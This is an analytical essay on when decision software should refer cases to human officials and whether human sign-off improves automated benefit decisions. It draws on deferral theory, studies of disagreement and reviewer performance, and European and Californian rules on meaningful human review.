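Chow's rule, which goes back to a 1970 analysis of the trade-off between errors and referrals, weighs the penalty for a mistake against the penalty for a review. Let a wrong decision carry a penalty of 1 and a review a penalty of c. The expected penalty is the software's probability of error if the software decides, and c if an official reviews the file, so the software should refer the file when its probability of error exceeds c.

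Suppose the agency thinks that a wrong decision does €600 of harm and a review takes €60 of an official's time. Then c is 0.1, and the software decides alone only if it is at least 90% sure. With two possible answers, the rule refers every file with a probability between c and 1 − c, here 0.1 and 0.9. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the exact probability outside that band makes no difference, so a file at 0.92 gets the same treatment as one at 0.99.

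The two possible mistakes may not be equally bad. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) sets out the general form of the rule, in which the software refers a case when the expected loss from deciding it reaches c, the loss assigned to a review. Suppose c is 0.4 and the software estimates a 0.7 probability that the claimant who says the letter never came is at fault. If wrongly blaming her and wrongly excusing her each carry a loss of 1, the software refers cases with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, so it finds her at fault without review. If the loss from wrongly blaming her rises to 4, the range widens to between 0.4 and 0.9, and her case goes to an official.

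The rule also needs accurate probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed they were fully known, and that later researchers found the rule performed poorly when the estimates were far off.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every review, however good or bad the reviewer is. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this fixed penalty with the expected loss from the person who would take over the case. Under their approach, called "learning to defer", the software refers a case when the person's expected loss is lower than its own.

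Madras and colleagues give the example of a program that detects melanoma but does badly on a kind without pigment. Chow's rule would send those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting that kind, the program should decide despite its uncertainty. They also advise referring fewer patients from a group if the doctor is biased against it.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) show in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, if all mistakes are equally serious and review adds no burden, software should refer a case exactly when its best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's. For example, if the software is 70% sure of a self-employed claimant's income, and officials get such incomes right 85% of the time because they can phone the accountant, an official should take the file.

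Chow's rule and learning to defer both assume that each case has a correct answer, since otherwise neither the software nor the official can make an error. There is a correct figure for a claimant's income, but there may be no correct answer to whether the claimant faces "undue hardship". Even if there is one, the agency has no agreed record of it.

### Why confidence can miss a contested case

Suppose 100 caseworkers read the file of the claimant who would have to give up her car to repay the debt, and 55 would waive the debt while 45 would recover it. An agency that trains its software on majority answers will record "waive" and discard the other 45 opinions. If the majority goes the same way on nearly all similar files, the software may give "waive" a probability of 0.95. That could be an accurate forecast of what the majority would say.

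Entropy measures how much is lost. For two answers with proportions p and 1 − p, it is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits if everyone agrees and 1 bit if they split evenly. The caseworkers' split has an entropy of 0.99 bits, while the software's report has only 0.29.

With c at 0.1, Chow's rule lets the software decide, because its probability of error is 0.05, below that threshold. Mozannar and Sontag's condition for learning to defer also fails to send the file to a person, because the software matches the majority 95% of the time and a randomly chosen caseworker only 55%. The caseworker's figure is low because caseworkers disagree about the file, so their disagreement keeps it from human review.

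Having the software predict the answer of one random caseworker does not fix this. If 55% of caseworkers would waive, the software can be right 55% of the time by always answering "waive", while a second random caseworker would agree with the first only 50.5% of the time (0.55² + 0.45²). Under the condition, the file would go to an official only if she was likely to have useful facts that the software lacked.

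Chow's rule is easier to repair. If the agency trains the software on all 100 answers, the software should report about 0.55, and the rule will refer the file. But the usual test of confidence penalises software that reports the split correctly. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) showed this using about 1,500 pairs of sentences, each with 100 human judgements about whether one sentence followed from the other. An imaginary predictor that reported the exact human split every time had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary language model. Its top answer always matched the majority, so the test counted any confidence below 100% as error.

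A standard adjustment cut the ordinary model's calibration error to 0.03, but its average distance from the split in human judgements only fell from 0.26 to 0.22. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise software as well calibrated even though it is no use for finding contested cases.

### Predicting how people would split

To train software to recognize how people split over a file, the agency needs many people's answers to that file, but its ordinary records contain only one official's decision on each. *DICES Dataset* (2023) describes such a collection for chatbot safety. A demographically balanced pool of raters gave about 70 ratings to each of 990 conversations and about 120 to each of another 350. Building a set of waiver files to match the larger group would take almost 70,000 readings, nearly seven times the agency's yearly caseload.

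*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), an account of a research competition, distinguishes between predicting the proportion of people who will give each answer and predicting what each individual will answer. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) takes the individual approach. Its software models every person who labelled the training data. The user then decides who sits on a jury, for example six officials and six people who have had to repay a benefit. For a new case, the software repeatedly draws jurors who fit that description, predicts their answers and combines them into a verdict. When deciding which cases to refer to a person, the agency would be more interested in how much the predicted jurors disagreed than in the verdict. A different jury might disagree about different cases, but anyone can see who is on the jury and object to its make-up.

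Software is still fairly weak at predicting disagreement from text alone. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, tested several methods on offensive, hateful and toxic comments. Predicted and actual variation in the ratings had a correlation of about 0.29 to 0.45, where 1 would be perfect.

They also measured how far raters split into two opposed camps, using an index that is 1 if half of them choose the low end of the scale and half the high end. One comment that divided raters condemned insults to women but quoted the insults. The models' predictions were less accurate for such comments and often underestimated how divided the raters were. An agency would most want to find these cases, since officials who all rate a hardship as moderate may simply agree that it is moderate.

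### Can language models recognise moral disagreement?

A language model might save the agency those 70,000 readings. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models reproduce the split in human opinion, using 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum and 51,776 human verdicts on whether the person had acted acceptably. Each model was asked about a dilemma as many times as there were human verdicts, and the proportions were compared. The models came close when people nearly all agreed. On the most divided dilemmas, the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points on average, enough to turn an even split into 84 to 16. They often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

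The models also relied on fewer values. Their ten most common values, including autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all those they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's ten most common. Prompting the models with sets of values drawn from people's explanations improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3%.

More reasoning does not necessarily help. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, studied models trained to reason on problems with a single checkable answer, such as mathematics. On items that divided human annotators, they beat comparable models without that training in only 18% of comparisons. They tended to predict answers as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. Much smaller models trained on thousands of human answers often did better than either kind. Both studies used models from 2025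 or earlier, so newer ones may have improved.

Comparing several models seems more promising than asking one to estimate how people would split. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 models and three doctoral students classify texts from 14 political science studies. In the studies where the students were more consistent, disagreement between the models, on a scale from 0 to 0.5, averaged 0.075 on texts the students agreed about and 0.250 on texts that divided them. The second figure roughly corresponds to an 11–2 vote among the models. The models therefore disagreed more where the students did, but an 11–2 vote would be a poor guide to how evenly people split.

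Wawer and Chudziak (*Knowing When to Escalate*, 2026) gave five copies of one model different instructions, such as to focus on harm, free expression or the law. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove each of 1,000 online comments and gave its reasons. The method looks for comments where the copies give similar reasons but reach different verdicts, which might indicate a conflict of values. The researchers tested how well it found the quarter of comments that divided human raters most. The chance that it ranked one of these above one of the remaining comments, a measure called AUROC, was 0.72. A single copy's stated confidence scored 0.61, and guessing would score 0.5.

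Agreement between models is less informative. In *ReviewMap* (2026), which classified comments in academic peer reviews, one panel of models differed from the human answer on 47 items. The panel was unanimous on 17 of them, so a check for disagreement would have missed over a third. Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026) found in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* that even when models matched most people's moral judgements, they gave different weight to considerations such as harm, justice and promise-keeping. An agency that compares only the answers would not notice this until a new kind of case produced different answers.

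### A detector at the benefits agency

Suppose 800 of the agency's 10,000 cases are contested, and a detector finds 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the uncontested ones. It refers 640 contested cases and 920 others to officials, and the software decides the remaining 160 contested cases without human review. Officials read 1,560 files, about six a day instead of 40, and 41% of those files are contested.

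This detector is probably better than the agency could expect. A detector this good would normally have an AUROC of at least 0.85, compared with Wawer and Chudziak's 0.72 on online comments. With an AUROC of 0.72, a detector has to flag about half of the uncontested cases to find 80% of the contested ones, assuming the scores for each group follow normal curves of equal width.

| | Assumed detector | Detector with AUROC 0.72 |
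|---|---|---|
| Contested cases referred | 640 | 640 |
| Other cases referred | 920 | about 4,660 |
| Total referred | 1,560 | about 5,300 |
| Share of referrals that are contested | 41% | about 12% |
| Contested cases missed | 160 | 160 |

With the weaker detector, officials would still read about half as many files as under universal sign-off. But only one in eight of those would be contested, little better than the one in twelve they would find by picking at random.

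An agency makes a value judgement when it sets the detector's cut-off, as with any method of choosing cases for officials, and another when it decides how large a minority makes a case contested. If 10 caseworkers in 100 would waive a debt and 90 would recover it, the agency has to decide whether 10 is enough. Wawer and Chudziak treated the top quarter as contested, which is reasonable for a test but would be arbitrary as a policy.

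Referring some cases to a person also doesn't count as human sign-off on the cases the software decides. Under Article 22, those 8,440 decisions would be solely automated, and the agency would still need a law authorising them.

### What disagreement can hide

A detector learns about disagreement from a panel, so it may learn little if the panel's members are too alike. If all the caseworkers trained in the same office under the same manager, they may agree that a car is a luxury, while claimants who work nights would disagree. A small panel can also miss disagreement. If one informed person in five would dissent, a random panel of five will still be unanimous about a third of the time.

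A caseworker may also disagree with the others only because she missed the second page of a bank statement or clicked the wrong box. Baan and colleagues call telling inherent disagreement from such noise an important challenge, and Wawer and Chudziak accept that a model's outputs cannot show the cause.

Unclear instructions are another source of disagreement. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one of their tasks, agreement among the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The agency could check for ignorance by giving the panel the missing facts and asking again, and for carelessness by showing the same people the same file a month later. Both checks are practical for a few hundred training files but hardly for every referral.

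The most serious difficulty may be that the software controls which of its own decisions people see. If it never refers night workers with cars, officials will never object to how it treats them. If the agency later retrains the detector on the referred files, the gap will persist. Managers with a backlog can also raise the cut-off and halve the number of referrals without changing the waiver rule.

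Random checks are a partial remedy. If the agency gives 400 of the 8,440 unreferred files to a panel before the letters go out, the panel should find about eight contested ones. That is too few for a precise estimate, but finding 40 would be a clear sign that the software is missing more contested cases than expected. Claimants should also be able to get their cases referred whatever the software predicts, since they may know something about their hardship that isn't in the file.

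### What the detectors can still do

Even a mediocre detector could add cases to those a fixed rule already reserves for officials. If the rule sends every refusal on hardship grounds to a person, the detector might pick out some waivers as well. A missed case would be no worse off than without the detector. This is much safer than using the detector to release cases from a reserved category, where each miss takes away a review the claimant would otherwise have had.

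Where officials already read every file, a detector could choose which ones get a second reader or more time. This wouldn't ensure that officials decide those files well, but two independent opinions on the claimant's car would at least show the agency whether its staff disagree. Nakamura and colleagues also suggest using disagreement between models to find unclear rules. If 200 of the 1,560 referred files depend on whether a car is a necessary expense, the agency's guidance on cars probably has a gap.

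## Do human reviewers improve automated decisions?

An official who has to approve each automated decision might catch the software's mistakes, let them through, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. Whether sign-off improves decisions depends on how often each happens. Researchers have studied this in laboratories, criminal courts and a child-protection office, mostly with software that predicts a fact, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again.

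### Trusting the software too much or too little

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. An official makes an omission error if she overlooks a problem, such as rent missing from the claimant's file, because the software didn't flag it. She makes a commission error if she follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. For example, the software might recommend "recover" because it has counted a savings account twice, and she might approve this even though the bank statement is on her screen. Green mentions a study in which police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

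People can also trust software too little. "Algorithm aversion" is the tendency to ignore a system's recommendations after seeing that they can be wrong, sometimes even when the system is clearly more accurate than the person. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) review earlier research on both tendencies in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They report that people are less prone to automation bias when they have to answer to others for their decisions, but may rely too much on software when tasks are complex or time is short. An official with 40 files a day may therefore rely on it too much.

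Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where a person could in principle find the right answer, and algorithm aversion in predictions of what people will do. A waiver file contains both kinds of question, so the same official might too readily accept the software's figure for the claimant's income and dismiss an accurate forecast of whether she will repay.

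An official may also trust the software more when it gives the answer she wants. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that judges in pretrial hearings selectively invoked risk scores to justify punitive measures. Similarly, an official who thinks most claimants are careless could cite the software when it recommends "recover" and dismiss it when it recommends "waive". The software would then make her decisions look more objective while hardly changing them.

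Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people can make worse decisions with highly accurate AI than with less accurate AI, because they have less reason to make an effort. The paper reports a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés.

### Is a person with software better than software alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, a statistical summary of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an official does under sign-off.

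On average, people with AI did better than people without it, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When the task was to choose between fixed options, like "waive" and "recover", this gap was 0.27 standard deviations.

Whether adding a person improved on the AI alone depended heavily on which was better to begin with. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's.

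One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves rather than the AI.

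Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference on average. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, an opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, reports a similar result from its writers' own experiment. Participants did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of practice. An agency therefore shouldn't assume that adding a paragraph of reasons to a recommendation such as "recover" will help its officials notice mistakes.

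Giving people and software separate parts of the task, as the Finnish law allows, might work better. Only three of the experiments did this. Their combined result was slightly positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

The experiments behind these averages varied widely in their results, and most took place on researchers' own test platforms, not in working offices. They also predate the language models of 2026. If newer models outperform officials at more tasks, the pattern suggests that sign-off will improve accuracy less often. That is an extrapolation, though, and an official may still have information that the model lacks.

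### Judges who override risk scores

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large American city between October 2016 and March 2020. Before each decision, the judge received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain the defendant. Judges could override the recommendation for any reason and did so in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

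It is hard to tell whether these overrides were mistakes. If a judge detains someone, nobody learns whether he would have missed his court date or committed a crime. Nor does anyone learn whether a waived debt would have been repaid. A judge may also release more people than the algorithm recommends because she values liberty more, rather than because she predicts badly.

The court assigned judges to similar cases more or less at random, which helped the researchers deal with the first problem. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so their cases helped show how defendants detained by other judges would have behaved. For the second problem, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, for example, they compared her results with those of releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. The comparison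 therefore measured how well each judge chose whom to release, regardless of how lenient she was.

On this measure, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm.

The successful judges were similar to the others in demographics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources than the less successful judges did, and less to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

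So an agency probably can't identify good reviewers by seniority. The court's judges generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. Judges with more time might have done better, but the benefits official with 40 files a day is similarly rushed.

Older experiments with members of the public had similar results. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) and a companion study, *Disparate Interactions*, tested how people use risk assessments. According to Green's later summary, algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people typically misjudge when to depart from it. Participants also showed racial bias in how they used the advice.

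### Screeners who noticed the wrong scores

The most encouraging field evidence comes from the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which calls to "screen in", or send for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk to the children. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, staff could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

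The county later discovered that some scores were wrong because database queries had returned zeros in place of information about a family's history. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen, using 11,802 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. Most of the scores were right or nearly right, but there were enough errors to test whether staff noticed them.

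Staff often noticed when a displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. They were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. They screened in 66% of the calls that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, and 57% of those it flagged by mistake.

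Staff made some use of the tool. After its introduction, they investigated more of the high-risk calls and fewer of the low-risk ones, although the overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think several conditions helped. Staff could listen to the call and look at the original records, so they could discover that a zero was wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A benefits official who sees only a score and a one-page summary would have neither advantage, and in ten years the agency may have nobody left who has assessed hardship without software. But the study was retrospective, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered.

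The findings about the screeners and the judges do not necessarily conflict. The Allegheny study tested whether people notice when software has used the wrong inputs, while the bail study tested whether people's overrides improve on software that is working normally. An official could be quite good at spotting that the software has recorded the claimant's rent as €0 and still be worse than the software at predicting whether she will repay.

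### How many errors does review remove?

Suppose the agency's software gets 500 of its 10,000 decisions wrong, assuming each case has a right answer. Officials review every file, correct 40% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly overturn 2% of the right ones. They remove 200 errors and add 190 (2% of 9,500), so 10,000 reviews reduce the number of errors from 500 to 490.

A 2% rate of wrong overrides sounds low, but there are 19 times as many right decisions as wrong ones. Let e be the software's error rate, c the share of wrong decisions that officials correct, and f the share of right decisions that they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

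c × e > f × (1 − e)

If 5% of automated decisions are wrong, an official's review reduces errors only if she is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. In the example, she is 20 times as likely.

| | Errors before review | Removed | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 500 | 200 | 190 | 490 |
| Officials correct 60% of wrong decisions | 500 | 300 | 190 | 390 |
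| Officials overturn only 1% of right decisions | 500 | 200 | 95 | 395 |
| Software makes more errors | 1,000 | 400 | 180 | 780 |
| Software makes fewer errors | 200 | 80 | 196 | 316 |

Halving the number of wrong overrides helps about as much as raising the correction rate from 40% to 60%. If the software improves and the officials don't, a review that was slightly useful becomes harmful.

Review can reduce errors and still cost more than it saves. If a wrong decision does €600 of harm and a review takes €60 of an official's time, reviewing every file costs €600,000. The 500 errors do €300,000 of harm, so review would cost more than it saved even if officials made no mistakes. Suppose the agency instead sends officials 1,500 files that contain 300 of the errors. At the original rates, officials remove 120 errors and add 24, a better result than they got from reading everything. But the reviews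 cost €90,000 and prevent €57,600 of harm. If officials corrected 60% of the errors in these files and still added 24, they would prevent €93,600 of harm, and the review would just pay for itself.

The kind of error matters too. If officials review only decisions to recover a debt, they can remove wrongful demands but can't create any, because every override is a waiver. If a wrongful demand is four times as bad as a wrongful waiver, removing 200 wrongful demands and adding 190 wrongful waivers is a large improvement, even though the total falls by only 10 errors. If officials review only waivers, every mistake they add is a wrongful demand. This difference is a stronger argument for having humans make refusals, as at Finnish Customs, than the overall error count.

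### Professionals who oversee a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers prevent discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to do timed sums and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they would return. They then trained AI models to predict how well these "applicants" would do. The generic models used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The fair models left both out.

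In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. They earned money according to how well the applicants had done. Of these professionals, 460 worked without AI, 474 saw a fair model's recommendations and 477 saw a generic model's. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

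The warning did not make the professionals more sceptical, and they were equally likely to follow fair and discriminatory advice. They favoured women when deciding without AI, no longer favoured women with the fair model, and favoured men with the generic model. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair model did not reduce nationality bias.

The professionals often rejected the AI's recommendations. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. The recommendations still moved their decisions towards discrimination on average. In a summary, EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, although real recruiters know more about applicants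 than six characteristics and may have to defend their choices to a colleague.

In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. A benefits official may likewise apply what she believes is the agency's policy on hardship, even if she thinks it is too strict.

Reviewers can also treat similar people unequally if some follow the software more than others. Albright, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithmic recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation made judges 30–40% more likely to set lenient bail, perhaps because they expected less blame if something went wrong. But some judges followed the recommendations more than others, which widened the gap in how often Black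 and white defendants with identical risk scores received lenient bail.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Green thinks that laws on human oversight rely on abilities that people don't have. Of the 41 policy documents he surveyed, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and 7 require "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that the restrictions in the first group are easy to evade by adding a nominal reviewer. The other two groups depend on reviewers recognising when the software is wrong, and most of the evidence suggests that they don't do this reliably.

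Green thinks such policies also make bad software easier to defend. Wisconsin's Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS, the tool that predicts rearrest, was imperfect, but allowed judges to use it in sentencing because they could exercise discretion. Allegheny County likewise cited its workers' discretion when it claimed that its tool had few unintended adverse effects.

Suppose tests show that the benefits software handles irregular wages badly. The agency could fix it or stop using it for those claimants, but it is cheaper to write in the manual that an official will check every decision. This may satisfy critics, even if the official cannot tell which files are affected.

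The evidence suggests that an agency can't assume its reviewers are effective without testing them, but it doesn't support a general rule that people can't oversee algorithms. The Allegheny staff corrected many wrong scores, as Green acknowledges, so the county's defence of its tool had some basis. One judge in ten also improved on the algorithm.

Green's worry about false security still applies after this correction, because it depends only on people expecting more from review than it delivers. Someone who hears that an official checks all 10,000 decisions would probably not guess that 490 of the 500 errors might remain. Green would require an agency to justify both the software and the proposed oversight in public before using them. He doesn't want governments to give up human oversight and automate freely.

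### When there is no outcome to check

Most of this research measures how well reviewers predict or establish facts. In the bail study, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, so the researchers could treat more misconduct at the same release rate as a worse result. Angelova and colleagues point out that this comparison is difficult in sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that risk scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. Later arrests alone can't show whether those sentences were better, because that also depends on how much punishment the defendants deserved.

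The waiver decision has the same problem. Suppose the software recommends recovering the €1,800, but an official waives the debt because the claimant would have to sell her car. Collecting the full amount would have shown only that she could pay, not that she should have had to. Nobody can classify the official's override or the software's recommendation as an error without first deciding what counts as undue hardship.

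Some studies use other standards. De-Arteaga and colleagues also compared the hotline staff's choices with those of social workers who later visited the families. Among investigated calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the rest. This is closer to a test of professional judgement, but it covers only the families that staff chose to investigate, and social workers may share the staff's views about when the state should intervene.

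The Joint Research Centre's experiment and Albright's study measure unequal treatment. Equal treatment is a value judgement too, but it has broad support and a basis in law. No comparable agreement exists on what makes hardship undue. A panel of experienced officials could grade the reviewers' decisions, but the grade would mean little if the panel split 55 to 45 over the car. The agency could also count how many refusals a court later reverses, but that would leave out everyone who never appealed.

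It is easier to test whether software changes the weight people give to different values, because the test needs no right answer. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) warn that a more accurate risk score may not improve a decision that balances risk against other goals, because it could distract from those goals. Participants in their experiments on pretrial release and lending became more risk-averse when they saw risk assessments, according to the NeurIPS talk summary *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*.

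The agency could run a similar test by giving the same file to two groups of 100 officials and showing the software's recommendation only to the second group. Suppose 55 officials in the first group waive the debt, but only 35 in the second do so after seeing the recommendation "recover". If the software had no facts that the officials lacked, the difference would not come from correcting errors. About 20 officials in the second group would have signed a value judgement that they would not have made by themselves.

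## What must a reviewer do for a sign-off to count?

The 20 officials who signed "recover" after seeing the software's recommendation took part in the decision in some sense. Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't specify whether that is enough to count as the meaningful involvement regulators require. European data protection authorities have tried to explain what meaningful involvement means in practice, and new laws in California and Colorado require some organisations to prove what their reviewers did.

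### Guidance from European regulators

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, published its final guidance on human intervention in July 2025. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the guidance as a set of examples and questions about people, technology, design, process and governance, intended to ensure that human intervention serves a practical purpose and is not merely symbolic. The authority's *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) reports that public bodies, companies and academics commented on an earlier version, and that some suggested extra questions. Questions help an agency find weaknesses in its own procedure, but they are probably less useful to a claimant who suspects that an official approved her file without reading it, because a list of questions has no obvious pass mark.

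The regulator was more specific with the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, which uses automated tools to select people as risks. In a letter of August 2025, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) asked for a plan to ensure that selection would have significant consequences for someone only after meaningful human intervention. According to the Belastingdienst, the regulator was concerned that such intervention did not always happen, or that the tax administration could not yet demonstrate it. An organisation whose officials read every file can therefore face the same concern if it keeps no record of what they did.

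British guidance is less settled. In March, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a draft of *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) to reflect the new Articles 22A to 22D. The draft was still under consultation in June, and the ICO will draw on it for a statutory code of practice.

The most detailed account is *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions use personal data. The paper, which isn't meant as legal interpretation, describes twelve mistaken assumptions about human oversight, such as that operators know what to do, that they have the authority to do it, and that a decision isn't automated if a human supervises it. The EDPS argues that a decision is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It recommends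 that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it were deciding by itself.

### Authority, information and pressure

The EDPS takes its four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to evaluate the output, the authority to override it, and "fitting intentions", such as wanting the decision to be fair. The EDPS also wants reviewers to have training and enough time.

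A reviewer's formal authority to override an algorithm may have little effect in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

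The benefits agency has an even closer precedent in Robodebt, the Australian system that compared claimants' reported income with tax records between 2016 and 2019 and issued demands for supposed overpayments. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. The EDPS treats this as a failure of "fitting intentions", but that phrase suggests a flaw in the employees' characters. An official who wants to be fair may still approve a doubtful demand if her manager judges her by how many files she finishes.

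Even expert reviewers need independent evidence. The EDPS cites a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. In another study, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants, and wrong recommendations did harm when they came with easy-to-follow explanations. So if the software recommends "recover" because the claimant "has sufficient disposable income", the official needs to see the bank statements as well as that explanation.

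She also needs some idea of what to look for. For tasks without a clear right answer, the EDPS wants organisations to give reviewers criteria for a good decision. This is sensible, since an official with no guidance on "undue hardship" may just accept the software's output. But if the manual states that a car is never a necessary expense, her sign-off shows that she applied the manual and little about whether she thinks it fair to make the claimant sell the car.

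### How much time does review take?

Suppose an official needs 20 minutes to read a waiver file, form a view and record it. The agency's 10,000 files a year then take about 3,300 hours. An official who spends six hours a day on files, 250 days a year, has 1,500 hours for them, so the agency needs a little over two officials. With only one, each file gets nine minutes on average. At ten seconds a file, she could approve all 10,000 in 28 hours, but she wouldn't have time to read most of the bank statements.

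The average can be misleading because some files take longer to review than others. The EDPS contrasts a quick check that a picture shows a person driving with a judgement about whether the driver is committing an offence. An official can also check a postmark much faster than she can assess a household's finances. If 6,000 of the files are as mechanical as the refusal on day 34 and take two minutes each, they use 200 hours and leave a single official 1,300 hours for the other 4,000, or 19.5 minutes each. An average of nine minutes could therefore mean careful work on the difficult files, or nine hurried minutes on every file.

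An agency should record review times separately for each kind of file. If a hardship file was open for only ten seconds, the log is fairly conclusive evidence that nobody reviewed it. A longer time doesn't prove that the official reviewed the file, since they might have left it open while doing something else.

### Corroboration in California

California's SB 947, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, will apply from 1 July 2027. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system when deciding to discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or if the employer can't corroborate it.

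The law requires an employer to corroborate software's output and tell the worker about it only if the employer relied "primarily" on the software, but it doesn't define "primarily". Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for poor attendance, and her manager skims her personnel file before agreeing. He may sincerely believe he based his decision on the file, though he would never have opened it without the recommendation.

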